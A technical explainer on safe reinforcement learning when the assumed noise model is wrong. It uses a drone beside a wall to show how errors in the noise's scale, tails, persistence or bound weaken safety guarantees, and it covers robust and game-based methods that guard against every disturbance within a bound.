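# Safe reinforcement learning when the assumed noise model is wrong

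## What safety guarantees in reinforcement learning assume about noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the system's state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the system may do. For example, a robot arm must not press too hard, and a drone must not touch a wall. Many methods come with a proof that the trained agent will stay within its limits. These proofs usually require an assumption about noise, the part of the system's behaviour that the agent can neither choose nor predict exactly. The assumption a proof requires depends on the guarantee it is meant to establish.

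### A drone beside a wall

Take a drone that has to stay clear of a wall on a windy day. Its state *s* is the gap to the wall in metres. Once a second it chooses an action *a*, the distance it tries to move, with positive numbers pointing away from the wall. The wind then pushes it by *w* metres, so the next gap is *s* + *a* + *w*. A real drone also has a velocity and a tilt, and the general form leaves room for them:

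next state = *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)

The function *f* is the dynamics. The disturbance *w* is whatever the current state and action do not determine, and the noise model is what a method assumes about *w*. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists wind gusts among the common external disturbances and describes modelling disturbances either as a random process with a distribution or as an unknown but bounded quantity. Some methods leave the disturbance out. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys a family of techniques for working out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Five of the 14 approaches it tabulates consider no disturbance.

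A policy gives the probability distribution of the agent's actions in each state. The transition kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state for each state and action. It follows from *f* and the distribution of *w*, because the probability that the drone lands in a region is the probability that the wind sends it there. If the drone hovers at 1 m and the wind is equally likely to push it up or down by 0.1 m, the kernel puts half the probability on 0.9 m and half on 1.1 m. The same drone can have a different kernel in a different wind. Leon and Kara (2026), in *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, write the kernel as an integral over the noise and show that it reduces to a single fixed kernel under the usual assumption that the noise is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every gust comes from the same distribution and carries no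 information about the next one.

The value function measures how well a policy does from a given state. It is the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | start in *s*]

### What each guarantee needs to know

The most popular way to add safety is to define a second value function for harm. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost to each state and action alongside the reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to its fit with ordinary value functions, since the same methods handle both. For the drone, the cost might be 1 for every second it spends within half a metre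 of the wall, with a limit of 2 per flight. The limit applies to the average, so nine flights with no cost and a tenth with 20 seconds too close to the wall would meet it exactly.

A guarantee on expected cost assumes a noise distribution even when nobody writes one down, because every expectation is taken under some transition kernel. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by averaging costs over the trajectories that the starting distribution, the policy and the transition function jointly produce. An agent that learns from experience estimates those averages from its training flights, so the guarantee implicitly assumes that the wind at deployment has the same distribution as the wind in training.

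A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay below a stated level. Wachi and colleagues define the joint version, which covers a whole episode, so the drone must have, say, a 99% probability of completing the entire flight without touching the wall. *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) requires the stated probability at each time step separately, which is much weaker at the same probability level. A drone that stays clear with 99% probability in each second, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred seconds.

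Both versions need a noise distribution because the safety margin is calculated from its tail. If the wind's push is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, pushes of more than 0.23 m towards the wall happen 1% of the time. A drone that aims for a gap of at least 0.23 m therefore meets a 1% limit for that second. This margin relies on the assumed shape and width of the distribution.

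Limiting an expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint, but a chance constraint does not necessarily keep the expected cost low. The probability that a drone touches the wall at least once never exceeds the expected number of seconds it spends in contact with it, so a tight enough limit on expected contact time also limits the probability of contact. However, a drone that hits the wall in only 1% of flights but then scrapes along it for 50 seconds has an expected contact time of half a second. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of failure, but training on it directly tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse, so they trained on a suitably chosen cumulative cost instead.

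Three of the seven formulations in Wachi and colleagues' survey allow no failures, requiring the safety limit to hold with probability 1. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, observe that such certainty is generally impossible when the noise is unbounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded because it gives some probability, however small, to disturbances larger than any fixed size.

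Given a bound on the disturbance, one can look for a robust invariant set, which is a set of states in which some controller can keep the system under any disturbance within the bound. Suppose the wind pushes the drone at most 0.3 m in a second and the motors can move it 0.5 m. Then every state clear of the wall belongs to such a set, because the motors can always overcome the wind. If the motors can move the drone only 0.2 m, no robust invariant set exists, because a steady worst-case wind pushes it 0.1 m closer to the wall every second until it hits, whatever the starting distance. Once the state includes velocity, the set also excludes some states in which the drone is still clear of the wall, such as when it is a metre away and approaching fast.

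The computation uses no probabilities, because the dynamics and the support of the disturbance (the range of values it can take) are enough, according to *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026). The paper also proves that, under a mild regularity condition on the noise, a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set. A drone in a closed room with Gaussian gusts will eventually meet a gust that is too strong, so any safety guarantee for it has to specify a time limit.

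### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function turns the idea of an invariant set into a test that a computer can run at every step. Let *h* be a function of the state that is zero or more only where the system has not failed. For the drone, *h* can simply be the gap. In the version for bounded disturbances that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use, *h* qualifies if every state with *h*(*s*) ≥ 0 satisfies

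max over *a* of min over *w* of *h*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) ≥ β(*h*(*s*))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. In words, some action exists for which even the worst disturbance leaves *h* at or above a floor, and the floor never drops below zero.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed action and changes any that could lead to failure, typically to the nearest action that passes the test. Suppose β allows the gap to halve at each step and the wind bound is 0.3 m. The drone is 1 m from the wall and the policy proposes to move 0.6 m closer. In the worst case that leaves a gap of 0.1 m, below the floor of 0.5 m, so the filter shortens the move to 0.2 m. Much of the appeal is that the learned policy can be anything. But the filter still relies on a noise model, and somebody had to supply the 0.3 m bound. Teuwen and colleagues' probabilistic version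 requires only that the condition hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, so its filter needs quantiles of the noise instead.

Papers generally state these premises openly. Okawa and colleagues assume that the disturbance follows "an n-dimensional normal distribution" with known mean and covariance. Teuwen and colleagues assume i.i.d. noise "for simplicity", and Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume i.i.d. Gaussian noise with mean zero. Oh and colleagues write that their bounded disturbance set, together with the other modelling assumptions, "delineates the operating conditions under which the guarantees are intended to hold". This leaves open how to tell whether a particular drone is within those conditions at a given time. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that most existing work on robust safe control assumes disturbances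 with known bounds, and that such assumptions are uncommon in practice.

### Where disturbances enter

Wind affects a drone's dynamics, but errors can also enter through its actuators and sensors. The motors may produce *a* + *v* when the policy outputs *a*, and the sensors may misread the state *s*, so that the policy acts on *s* + *e*. The training simulations of Mestres and colleagues include all three kinds of error. Random changes to a drone's velocity and drag affect the dynamics, changes to its thrust coefficient and delays in its commands affect the actuators, and errors in a humanoid robot's joint encoders affect the sensors.

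In the wall example, an actuator error adds to the wind's push, so *w* can include it. A sensor error is harder to include. If the drone is 0.2 m from the wall but its sensor reads 0.5 m, it picks the wrong action even though the wind and the kernel are unchanged. Okawa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the controller observes the state directly. From here on, this report mainly covers disturbances to the dynamics.

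The word "noise" also covers things that are not random. The disturbance *w* in Oh and colleagues' framework includes unknown model error as well as outside forces, so it includes the effect of a drone being heavier than its designer believed. Wendl and colleagues represent model uncertainty separately, using a set of plausible dynamics *f* that narrows as data accumulate and a noise term that remains however much the agent learns.

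### Ways a noise model can be wrong

Misspecification is a difference between the assumed noise model and the true disturbance at deployment. Strong or erratic wind is not misspecification if the model describes it correctly. The drone may have to keep a wide margin, or the task may be impossible, but the guarantee still holds. If the guarantee is a chance constraint, a breach does not prove that the model is wrong. A drone with a true 1% risk per flight will hit the wall three or more times in a hundred flights about 8% of the time. If the guarantee instead assumes a bound on the disturbance, a single push above that bound proves the model wrong.

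The Wasserstein-1 distance measures the mismatch between two distributions as the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose the model gives calm air a probability of 0.9 and a 0.5 m push a probability of 0.1, while the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.1 of probability over 0.5 m, so the distance is 0.05 m. Total variation, which Leon and Kara use, measures how much probability must be moved but not how far. If the push were 5 m, the Wasserstein-1 distance would rise tenfold and the total variation would not change.

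The simplest errors are in scale and bias. If the model assumes Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the true pushes are also Gaussian but with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the error is in scale and the Wasserstein-1 distance is about 0.08 m. Bias is an error in the average. If the model assumes the wind pushes equally in both directions, but a steady breeze adds 0.05 m towards the wall every second, the distance is exactly 0.05 m.

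Errors in the tails are harder to see. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) notes that noise in real applications is often not Gaussian, and assumes only that it is sub-Gaussian, which includes all bounded distributions and others with light tails. This broader class still excludes heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. If the drone's wind follows the model 99.9% of the time but pushes the drone 2 m in the remaining 0.1%, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the actual and assumed distributions is only about 2 mm, yet a single such push carries the drone into a wall a metre away.

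Comparing the noise model with the real noise one step at a time can miss dependence over time, such as a gust that lasts several steps. If ten pushes are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.3 m. If the same push is repeated ten times, the sum has a standard deviation of 1 m, even though each push on its own still matches the model. Leon and Kara name wireless scheduling, sensor networks and networked control systems as applications whose disturbances are too complex for the i.i.d. assumption. When pushes are dependent, the gap alone is no longer an adequate state, because the drone's recent drift helps predict the next push.

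The distribution may also change over time. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) simulates a disturbance whose strength shifts back and forth between mostly small and mostly large values, unknown to the controller, but never exceeds a fixed maximum. A noise model that assumed only this maximum would be correct throughout, even though any fixed distribution would be wrong most of the time.

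The two remaining errors are dependence on the state, where the disturbance is stronger in some places than in others, and a bound that the true disturbance exceeds. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) shows how a disturbance that varies with position can make a bound inadequate. In its experiment, a small quadrotor learned to follow a slow up-and-down path under a safety controller built to withstand any vertical disturbance of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The researchers considered that range ample for the errors of their simple flight model. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor, pointed slightly upwards, which affected the quadrotor more as it descended. The sideways airflow made the quadrotor work harder to stay level, and this produced a vertical force that the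 model did not include. Without a check of the model against sensor measurements, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground.

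## How a wrong noise model changes the transitions and breaks the guarantee

A safety proof holds only for the transition kernel, or the set of possible pushes, that it assumes, and a wrong noise model makes that assumption wrong. Suppose the designer assumed that the wind's push *w* has the distribution ν, but the true distribution is μ. Under ν, a drone hovering 1 m from the wall ends up 0.9 m or 1.1 m away with equal probability. If the true wind adds a steady push of 0.05 m towards the wall, the drone actually ends up 0.85 m or 1.05 m away. The designer's next-state distribution is wrong even though the state, the action and the dynamics *f* are right. The same error occurs at every other distance from the wall and for every other action.

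### From the noise to the transitions

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, bound how far apart the two kernels can be. They need *f* to be Lipschitz in *w*, which means that there is a constant *L* such that changing the push by some distance never changes the next state by more than *L* times that distance. Then, for every state and action,

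*d* ≤ *L* × W₁(μ, ν)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance and *d*, the kernel distance, is the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between the true and assumed next-state distributions over all states and actions.

W₁(μ, ν) is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one noise distribution into the other. A plan that achieves this minimum also turns one next-state distribution into the other. Wherever it moves probability from a push *w* to a push *w*′, the next state moves from *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) to *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*′), which is at most *L* times as far. The average move between next states is therefore at most *L* · W₁(μ, ν), and another plan may make it shorter. For the drone, *L* is 1 because the push adds directly to the gap, and the breeze gives a kernel distance of exactly 0.05 m.

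The lemma assumes the same μ for all states. If the disturbance depends on the state, as with the fan in Fisac and colleagues' experiment, the bound must use the largest distance at any state.

### How far the expected cost can move

Take a fixed policy and let *V*(*s*) be its expected discounted cost from state *s*, with the subscript μ for the true noise and ν for the assumed noise. In both cases *V* equals the cost now plus γ times the expected *V* at the next state *s*′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

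*V*_μ(*s*) − *V*_ν(*s*) = γ E_μ[*V*_μ(*s*′) − *V*_ν(*s*′)] + γ (E_μ[*V*_ν(*s*′)] − E_ν[*V*_ν(*s*′)])

Let *D* be the largest gap between the two value functions at any state. The part with *V*_μ(*s*′) − *V*_ν(*s*′) is the same gap one step later, so it contributes at most γ*D*. The rest is the effect of drawing a single next state from the wrong distribution. If *V*_ν never changes by more than *K* per metre, that effect is at most γ*Kd*. So *D* ≤ γ*D* + γ*Kd*, which rearranges to

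*D* ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × *K* × *d*

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. It is this large because the same small error recurs at each of the about 100 steps that carry most of the discount weight.

Suppose a drone is trying to hold its position near the wall, and its autopilot removes a tenth of any offset each second. If *x* is the offset towards the wall in metres, the next offset is 0.9*x* + *w*. The cost is 1 per metre of offset towards the wall, with a credit for offsets away from it. An extra metre now adds 1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …, or about 9.2, to the total cost, and this is *K*. The breeze of 0.05 m can therefore raise the expected cost by at most 99 × 9.17 × 0.05, or about 45. The actual increase is also about 45, because the breeze shifts every push towards the wall and the drone ends up hovering half a metre closer to it. For other errors the bound can be very loose. If the true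 gusts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m instead of 0.1 m, the bound allows an increase of about 72, but the actual increase is zero because the larger pushes cancel on average.

The agent has usually also used the wrong noise model to choose its policy. Zhou and colleagues show that the chosen policy's cost in the true wind exceeds that of the best policy for that wind by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) × *Kd*, where *K* is now that of the best policy under the assumed noise. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can underestimate the cost of the policy it picked and overestimate the cost of the one it rejected. For a CMDP, the fixed-policy bound is more useful. If a policy's expected discounted cost is below its limit by more than *D* under the assumed wind, it is still below the limit in the true wind.

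All of this requires *K* to be finite. Zhou and colleagues show that it is when the cost is Lipschitz and γ*L*ₓ is below 1, where *L*ₓ is the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. The position-holding drone has *L*ₓ = 0.9. A system that amplifies small differences between states may fail the condition.

### How the error grows during a flight

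*L*ₓ also determines how far the drone's predicted position drifts from its true position. If the predicted and true position distributions are a distance *e* apart now, they are at most *L*ₓ*e* + *d* apart a second later. With *d* = 0.05 m and *L*ₓ = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 0.5 m. With *L*ₓ = 1, when nothing pulls the drone back, it can reach 2.5 m after 50 seconds. With *L*ₓ = 1.1, the bound after 50 seconds is 58 m, which is too large to be useful.

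*On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding growth rate for an agent that predicts its own return by running a learned model forward. Over *H* steps, the error in the predicted return grows in proportion to the smallest of *H*², *H*/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ)². The *H*² term arises because the error grows with each step and these errors add up over all the steps. With γ = 0.99, doubling a flight from 40 to 80 seconds can therefore quadruple the error. Beyond about 100 seconds the error stops growing, but only because discounting gives little weight to anything that happens later, even the drone hitting the wall after ten minutes.

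### Why a hard limit escapes the bound

The cost bound depends on the Lipschitz constant *K*, and a hard limit has no finite *K* because failure jumps from 0 to 1 when the drone touches the wall. Suppose a manoeuvre always ends 1 mm from the wall under the assumed noise, but the true noise always carries the drone 2 mm further. The Wasserstein-1 distance is only 2 mm, but the probability of contact rises from 0 to 1. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) describes the general case. When two distributions each put all their probability on a single point, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the gap between the points, while the total variation is at its maximum for any nonzero gap. The Lipschitz bound also does not apply to many CMDP costs, such as a cost of 1 for every second within half a metre of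 the wall, which jumps at half a metre.

A weaker bound survives if one replaces the edge with a ramp. Take a function that equals 1 past the limit and falls steadily to 0 over a distance δ on the safe side. Its slope is 1/δ, so its expected value changes by at most *d*/δ when the noise changes, and therefore

true probability of a breach ≤ assumed probability of coming within δ of the limit + *d*/δ

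With *d* = 2 mm and δ = 0.1 m, the last term is 0.02. If the designer had allowed a breach probability of 0.001 per step, this term alone is twenty times the limit, and reducing it to 0.001 would require a kernel distance of 0.1 mm. A wider ramp also reduces the term, but the drone then has to stay further from the wall. An error of 2 mm is plausible, because gusts that move the drone 2 m and occur in 0.1% of seconds would produce it.

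If the total variation distance between two noise distributions is 0.001, the chance of a breach in one step differs by at most 0.001. But total variation is a very demanding measure, because a noise model that gives equal weight to each recorded gust is at the maximum distance from any smooth distribution, however many gusts the designer has recorded.

*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses noise samples to calibrate regions that should contain the system's state with a chosen probability. Its guarantee includes a term for the coverage lost when the noise at test time differs from the calibration noise, but someone has to supply an upper bound on that loss. The difference was minimal in the paper's simulation and hardware experiments, so they give little evidence about the effect of a large one.

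### A margin for the wrong wind

Suppose the drone may breach its limit with probability at most 0.001 in any second. The designer assumes Gaussian pushes with standard deviation σ = 0.1 m and therefore keeps a margin of 3.09σ, about 31 cm. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times as large, the same 31 cm is only 2.06 standard deviations. The designer could instead get the variance right but the shape of the distribution wrong. For example, the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks roughly like a Gaussian but has much heavier tails.

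| True wind | Breach probability per second, margin 3.09σ | At least one breach in 100 seconds | Breach probability per second, margin 4.75σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as assumed | 0.0010 | 9.5% | 0.000001 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1.5σ | 0.0197 | 86% | 0.0008 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, same variance | 0.0064 | 47% | 0.0019 |

The figures for 100 seconds assume independent pushes and come from 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the probability per second.

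In the last column, the designer wants a breach probability of one in a million and widens the margin to 4.75σ. In the Student-t wind, the true probability is about 1,900 times the intended one, compared with 6.4 times at the narrower margin. With a 5% allowance, the Gaussian model would have been too cautious, because the Student-t wind would breach the margin only 3.3% of the time. A stricter guarantee depends more on the tail of the distribution, where the designer has the least data.

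*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight, uses a similar margin. During training, its method subtracts the next state predicted by a simple flight model from the measured one and treats the difference as the disturbance. It uses these differences to learn the disturbance's distribution over the next few steps, which it assumes is roughly Gaussian, and sets bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean. Because the estimate keeps updating, the method can adjust to a wind that is stronger than expected. It would not adjust to the Student-t wind, which has the same variance as the Gaussian and so produces the same bounds. Gaussian pushes fall outside these bounds in 0.27% of steps, and Student-t pushes in 1.4%. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one such push is 24% for the Gaussian and 75% for the Student-t.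 According to the paper, the framework is not tied to the Gaussian, and users can change the bounds as long as the true disturbance is well behaved.

### Gusts that persist

The position-holding drone's next offset is 0.9*x* + *w*, where *w* is a Gaussian push with standard deviation 0.1 m. If the pushes are independent, the long-run variance *v* of the offset satisfies *v* = 0.81*v* + 0.01, so the long-run standard deviation is 0.23 m.

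If each push keeps the same distribution but has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, 0.64 with the one before that, and so on, the autopilot cannot fully correct for one push before the next arrives, usually in the same direction. The long-run variance rises by a factor of (1 + 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 6.1, and the standard deviation rises about 2.5 times, to 0.57 m. A designer who allowed 3.09 of the original standard deviations, or 0.71 m, would expect the drone to be beyond that point 0.1% of the time, but it is now beyond it about 11% of the time.

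The kernel lemma does not reveal the mismatch, because it assumes independent pushes and the distance between the true and assumed distributions of a single push is zero. The mismatch appears only when the state includes the previous push. After a push of 0.2 m, the next push has a mean of 0.16 m and a standard deviation of 0.06 m, whereas the designer assumed a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

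Persistence can also lower the chance that a flight has any breach. In the margin example, only the current push matters, so positively correlated Gaussian gusts would bunch the breaches into fewer flights. The chance of at least one breach in 100 seconds would fall below 9.5%.

### A bound that is too small

The designer could instead assume that no push exceeds *b*. Under that assumption, the position-holding drone stays within 10*b* of its target if it starts there. When the offset is 10*b*, the autopilot reduces it to 9*b*, and the worst push brings it back to 10*b*. With *b* = 0.1 m, the offsets within 1 m form a robust invariant set.

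Suppose the wind blows steadily at 1.2*b*, or 0.12 m a second. The drone now settles at 12*b*, or 1.2 m. Starting from its target, it passes the 1 m limit in the 18th second. A single push of 0.12 m would take the drone past the limit only if it was already more than 0.98 m out, so the wind can exceed its assumed bound many times before the drone crosses the limit.

In this case, a 20% error in the bound leads to a 20% overshoot only because the autopilot pulls harder as the offset grows. If its motors could correct at most 0.1 m a second, just enough for the assumed wind, the drone would drift another 0.02 m every second once past 1 m, and the overshoot would grow without limit.

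Some disturbances have no correct bound. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* gives the example of robots that estimate their own state, either with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements, or while mapping their surroundings. The uncertainty in these estimates is unbounded, so a designer whose method needs a bound has to cut the distribution off somewhere and accept that some errors will exceed the cutoff.

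### Into unfamiliar states

So far the policy has stayed the same while the noise changed. A learned policy also relies on estimates that are accurate only where the agent had enough data. In 10,000 seconds of training with independent gusts, the position-holding drone is more than 0.71 m towards the wall for about 10 seconds. In persistent gusts, it is there for more than 1,000 of every 10,000 seconds. Its value estimates for those states depend on about ten observations from training, or on a neural network's extrapolation from nearby states. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may choose a bad action, which can take it to states where it has even less data. It might also extrapolate correctly and steer back.

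Fröhlich and colleagues study a similar problem in which the policy changes but the environment does not. They show that the true improvement from a policy update is at least the improvement the learned model predicts, minus the model's errors under the old and new policies. The error under the new policy depends on how well the model generalises, because the agent has not yet collected data with that policy. They therefore replay recorded transitions and use the learned model only to predict how a different action would have changed the outcome. The model's error cancels completely for the recorded actions. But the replayed transitions still contain the training wind, so this method does not protect a drone that later meets a different wind.

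Feedback makes the effect of a wrong noise model harder to predict. A different wind changes the path of a drone that follows a fixed list of commands. If the drone reacts to its position, the wind also changes its commands. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) find that, for linear systems, the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour depends on which feedback controller the designer picks. The designer therefore can't measure the error once and apply it to every candidate controller.

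Agents that cannot observe their state directly may also use the wrong noise model to estimate it, which adds a further error. Demirci and colleagues distinguish this case from one where the controller only uses a policy designed for the wrong model. Suppose a drone measures its position every second with an error of standard deviation 0.2 m, and its Kalman filter assumes gusts of 0.1 m when they are really 0.2 m. The filter then gives too much weight to its predictions. It calculates a position uncertainty of 12.5 cm, but the actual error is 18.3 cm. With the correct wind model, the error would be 15.7 cm.

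### Why the training logs look normal

If the agent trains in a simulator that draws its wind from ν, every figure in the log, including the average cost and the number of breaches, is an estimate under ν. Longer training makes these figures more precise but no closer to their values under the real wind.

To extract real gusts from a system's logs, the designer has to subtract the predicted next state from the recorded one, so any error in the assumed dynamics ends up in the result. Suppose the autopilot leaves 95% of the offset *x* each second, but the designer believes it leaves 90%. The extracted disturbance is then *w* + 0.05*x*, where *w* is the real gust. If the drone stayed within 0.2 m of its target during training, the error is at most 1 cm, which is easy to overlook among gusts of 10 cm. At an offset of 1 m, the error is 5 cm, and it always points away from the target.

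Micheli and colleagues describe a second source of false reassurance, known in optimisation as the optimizer's curse. When a designer picks the controller that performs best on a small set of recorded disturbances, its predicted performance tends to be better than its real performance. Suppose ten controllers are equally good, and the estimate of each one's performance has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten estimates will on average overstate the true performance by about 1.5. An incorrect model adds to the problem, because the designer is then also selecting controllers whose predicted performance benefits from the model's mistakes.

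Even a correct record of the gusts may be too short to reveal the error. In the Student-t wind, with the margin at 3.09σ, a 100-second flight has no breach 53% of the time. A 1,000-second flight would have about six breaches instead of the one the designer expects, which should raise suspicion. With the margin at 4.75σ, even a 1,000-second flight has a 15% chance of no breach, although the true risk is about 1,900 times the intended risk.

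A log also cannot record wind that arrives after training. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* simulates a disturbance whose strength drifts but whose direction is completely random, so the average push stays zero and a check for bias would find nothing. Every push is smaller than half the fixed maximum at the calm extreme and larger than half at the strong extreme, where the typical (root-mean-square) push is about 2.6 times as large. A designer who collected data only in the calm phase could estimate its distribution perfectly and still underestimate the later wind by much more than the factor of 1.5 that raised the drone's risk per flight from 9.5% to 86%.

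## Guarding against every disturbance within a bound

A designer who assumes a distribution for the wind can be wrong about its width, its tails or its dependence over time. The designer can instead assume only that no push exceeds a certain size, and build a controller that copes with every sequence of pushes up to that size.

### The case for a bound

If the position-holding drone starts at its target, it stays within 1 m of it as long as no push exceeds 0.1 m, even if the pushes favour one direction, depend on where the drone is, or come in long runs. In the earlier example, persistent gusts put the drone beyond its margin 11% of the time, when the designer had planned for 0.1%. Persistent gusts within the 0.1 m bound cannot move it past the 1 m limit, because the designer calculated that limit by assuming a steady push of 0.1 m.

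The guarantee also has no time limit. A robust invariant set keeps the drone safe for as long as disturbances stay within the bound, whereas the small risk that a probabilistic guarantee allows each second adds up over a long flight. The designer has to justify only one number, the bound, rather than the whole shape of a distribution.

The drawback is that the worst sequence of pushes may be very unlikely. If the pushes are independent and equally likely to be 0.1 m in either direction, the drone's offset has a standard deviation of only 0.23 m, but the designer still has to keep a full metre clear.

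### Safety as a game against the wind

For the position-holding drone, the worst wind is obviously a steady one. For more complicated systems, the designer has to search for the worst disturbance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by treating safety as a game. The controller picks actions to keep the system away from failure, and an imaginary opponent picks disturbances within the bound to push it into failure. The opponent may react to the controller's current action but cannot foresee later ones.

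As before, let *h*(*s*) be a margin that is negative once the system has failed, such as the gap to the wall. The safety value function *V*ₕ(*s*) is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from state *s* if both players play perfectly. In discrete time it satisfies

*V*ₕ(*s*) = min{ *h*(*s*), max over *a* of min over *w* of *V*ₕ(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) }

because the worst moment is either now or later. The states with *V*ₕ ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set within the limits. From any other state, the opponent can force a failure.

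Suppose the drone is moving towards the wall at speed *v*. Its motors can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, and the wind by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case the drone brakes at only 0.5 m/s² and needs *v*² metres to stop, so *V*ₕ = *s* − *v*². At 1 m from the wall and 0.8 m/s, the value is 0.36 m. At the same distance and 1.2 m/s, it is −0.44 m, so the wind can force a collision.

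In continuous time, where *f* gives the rate at which the state changes, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

min{ *h* − *V*ₕ, ∂*V*ₕ/∂*t* + max over *a* of min over *w* of ∇*V*ₕ · *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) } = 0

Either the present moment is the worst one, so *V*ₕ equals *h*, or *V*ₕ stays constant along the path that perfect play produces. A solver sets *V*ₕ = *h* at a final time and works backwards until the values stop changing.

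The result works as a safety filter. A learning agent can take any action while *V*ₕ is positive, and the safe action takes over when *V*ₕ reaches zero. Fisac and colleagues use the action that raises *V*ₕ fastest rather than the nearest acceptable one, because this leaves some slack if the model is slightly wrong.

They also prove that it is enough for the bound to hold at every state where *V*ₕ equals a single non-negative value, which can be chosen freely. If that value is 0.3 m, a drone that starts with a higher *V*ₕ has to pass through one of these states before its *V*ₕ can fall below 0.3 m, and the safe action can turn it back there.

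The main practical obstacle is computation. The standard solver stores *V*ₕ on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at five or six variables.

### Learning the safe set by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can approximate *V*ₕ without a grid. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this with policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first finds the value of the current policy against the worst disturbance it could face. The second changes the policy so that, in each state, it picks the action whose worst outcome has the highest value. The researchers prove that the values never fall from one round to the next and converge to those of the best possible policy.

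The proof needs a discount factor γₕ, because without one, repeated updates from different starting guesses need not converge to the same answer. The discounted update is

new *V*ₕ(*s*) = (1 − γₕ) *h*(*s*) + γₕ min{ *h*(*s*), max over *a* of min over *w* of *V*ₕ(*s*′) }

where *s*′ is the next state. The discount makes the values too optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 now and the opponent can force it to −1 after *n* steps, where it stays. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γₕⁿ. With γₕ = 0.99, this is positive for any failure at least 69 steps away, so the method would count the state as safe. The error disappears as γₕ approaches 1, and Li and colleagues assume a value close enough to 1.

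The convergence proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. For continuous systems, the researchers train neural networks for the safety value, the safest policy and the opponent. The safest policy stays as far from the limits as it can, which is rarely what the task requires. They therefore train another policy to earn reward while keeping the safety value at or above zero. They enforce this condition with a penalty on the average over sampled states, so it may not hold in every state.

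They first tested the method on a system much like the braking drone, with position and speed limits and a disturbance half as strong as the controls. The learned safe sets closely matched the exact ones. They then tried two simulated tasks, again with disturbances of up to half the maximum control. In one, a cart had to reach a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a quadrotor had to trace a circle while staying within a band of heights. The baselines included a CMDP method and a reachability method that ignores disturbances. Over five training runs, both violated the limits substantially against the learned opponent, while the new method finished training with no violations. Without any disturbance, the new method's reward was comparable to that of these two baselines.

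This opponent had learned alongside the new method's own policy. It was used as the worst disturbance, but a worse one may exist, and it never exceeded the bound. The agent also broke the limits often during training, so Li and colleagues say training has to take place in a simulator. The simulator has to represent the real system and the right bound.

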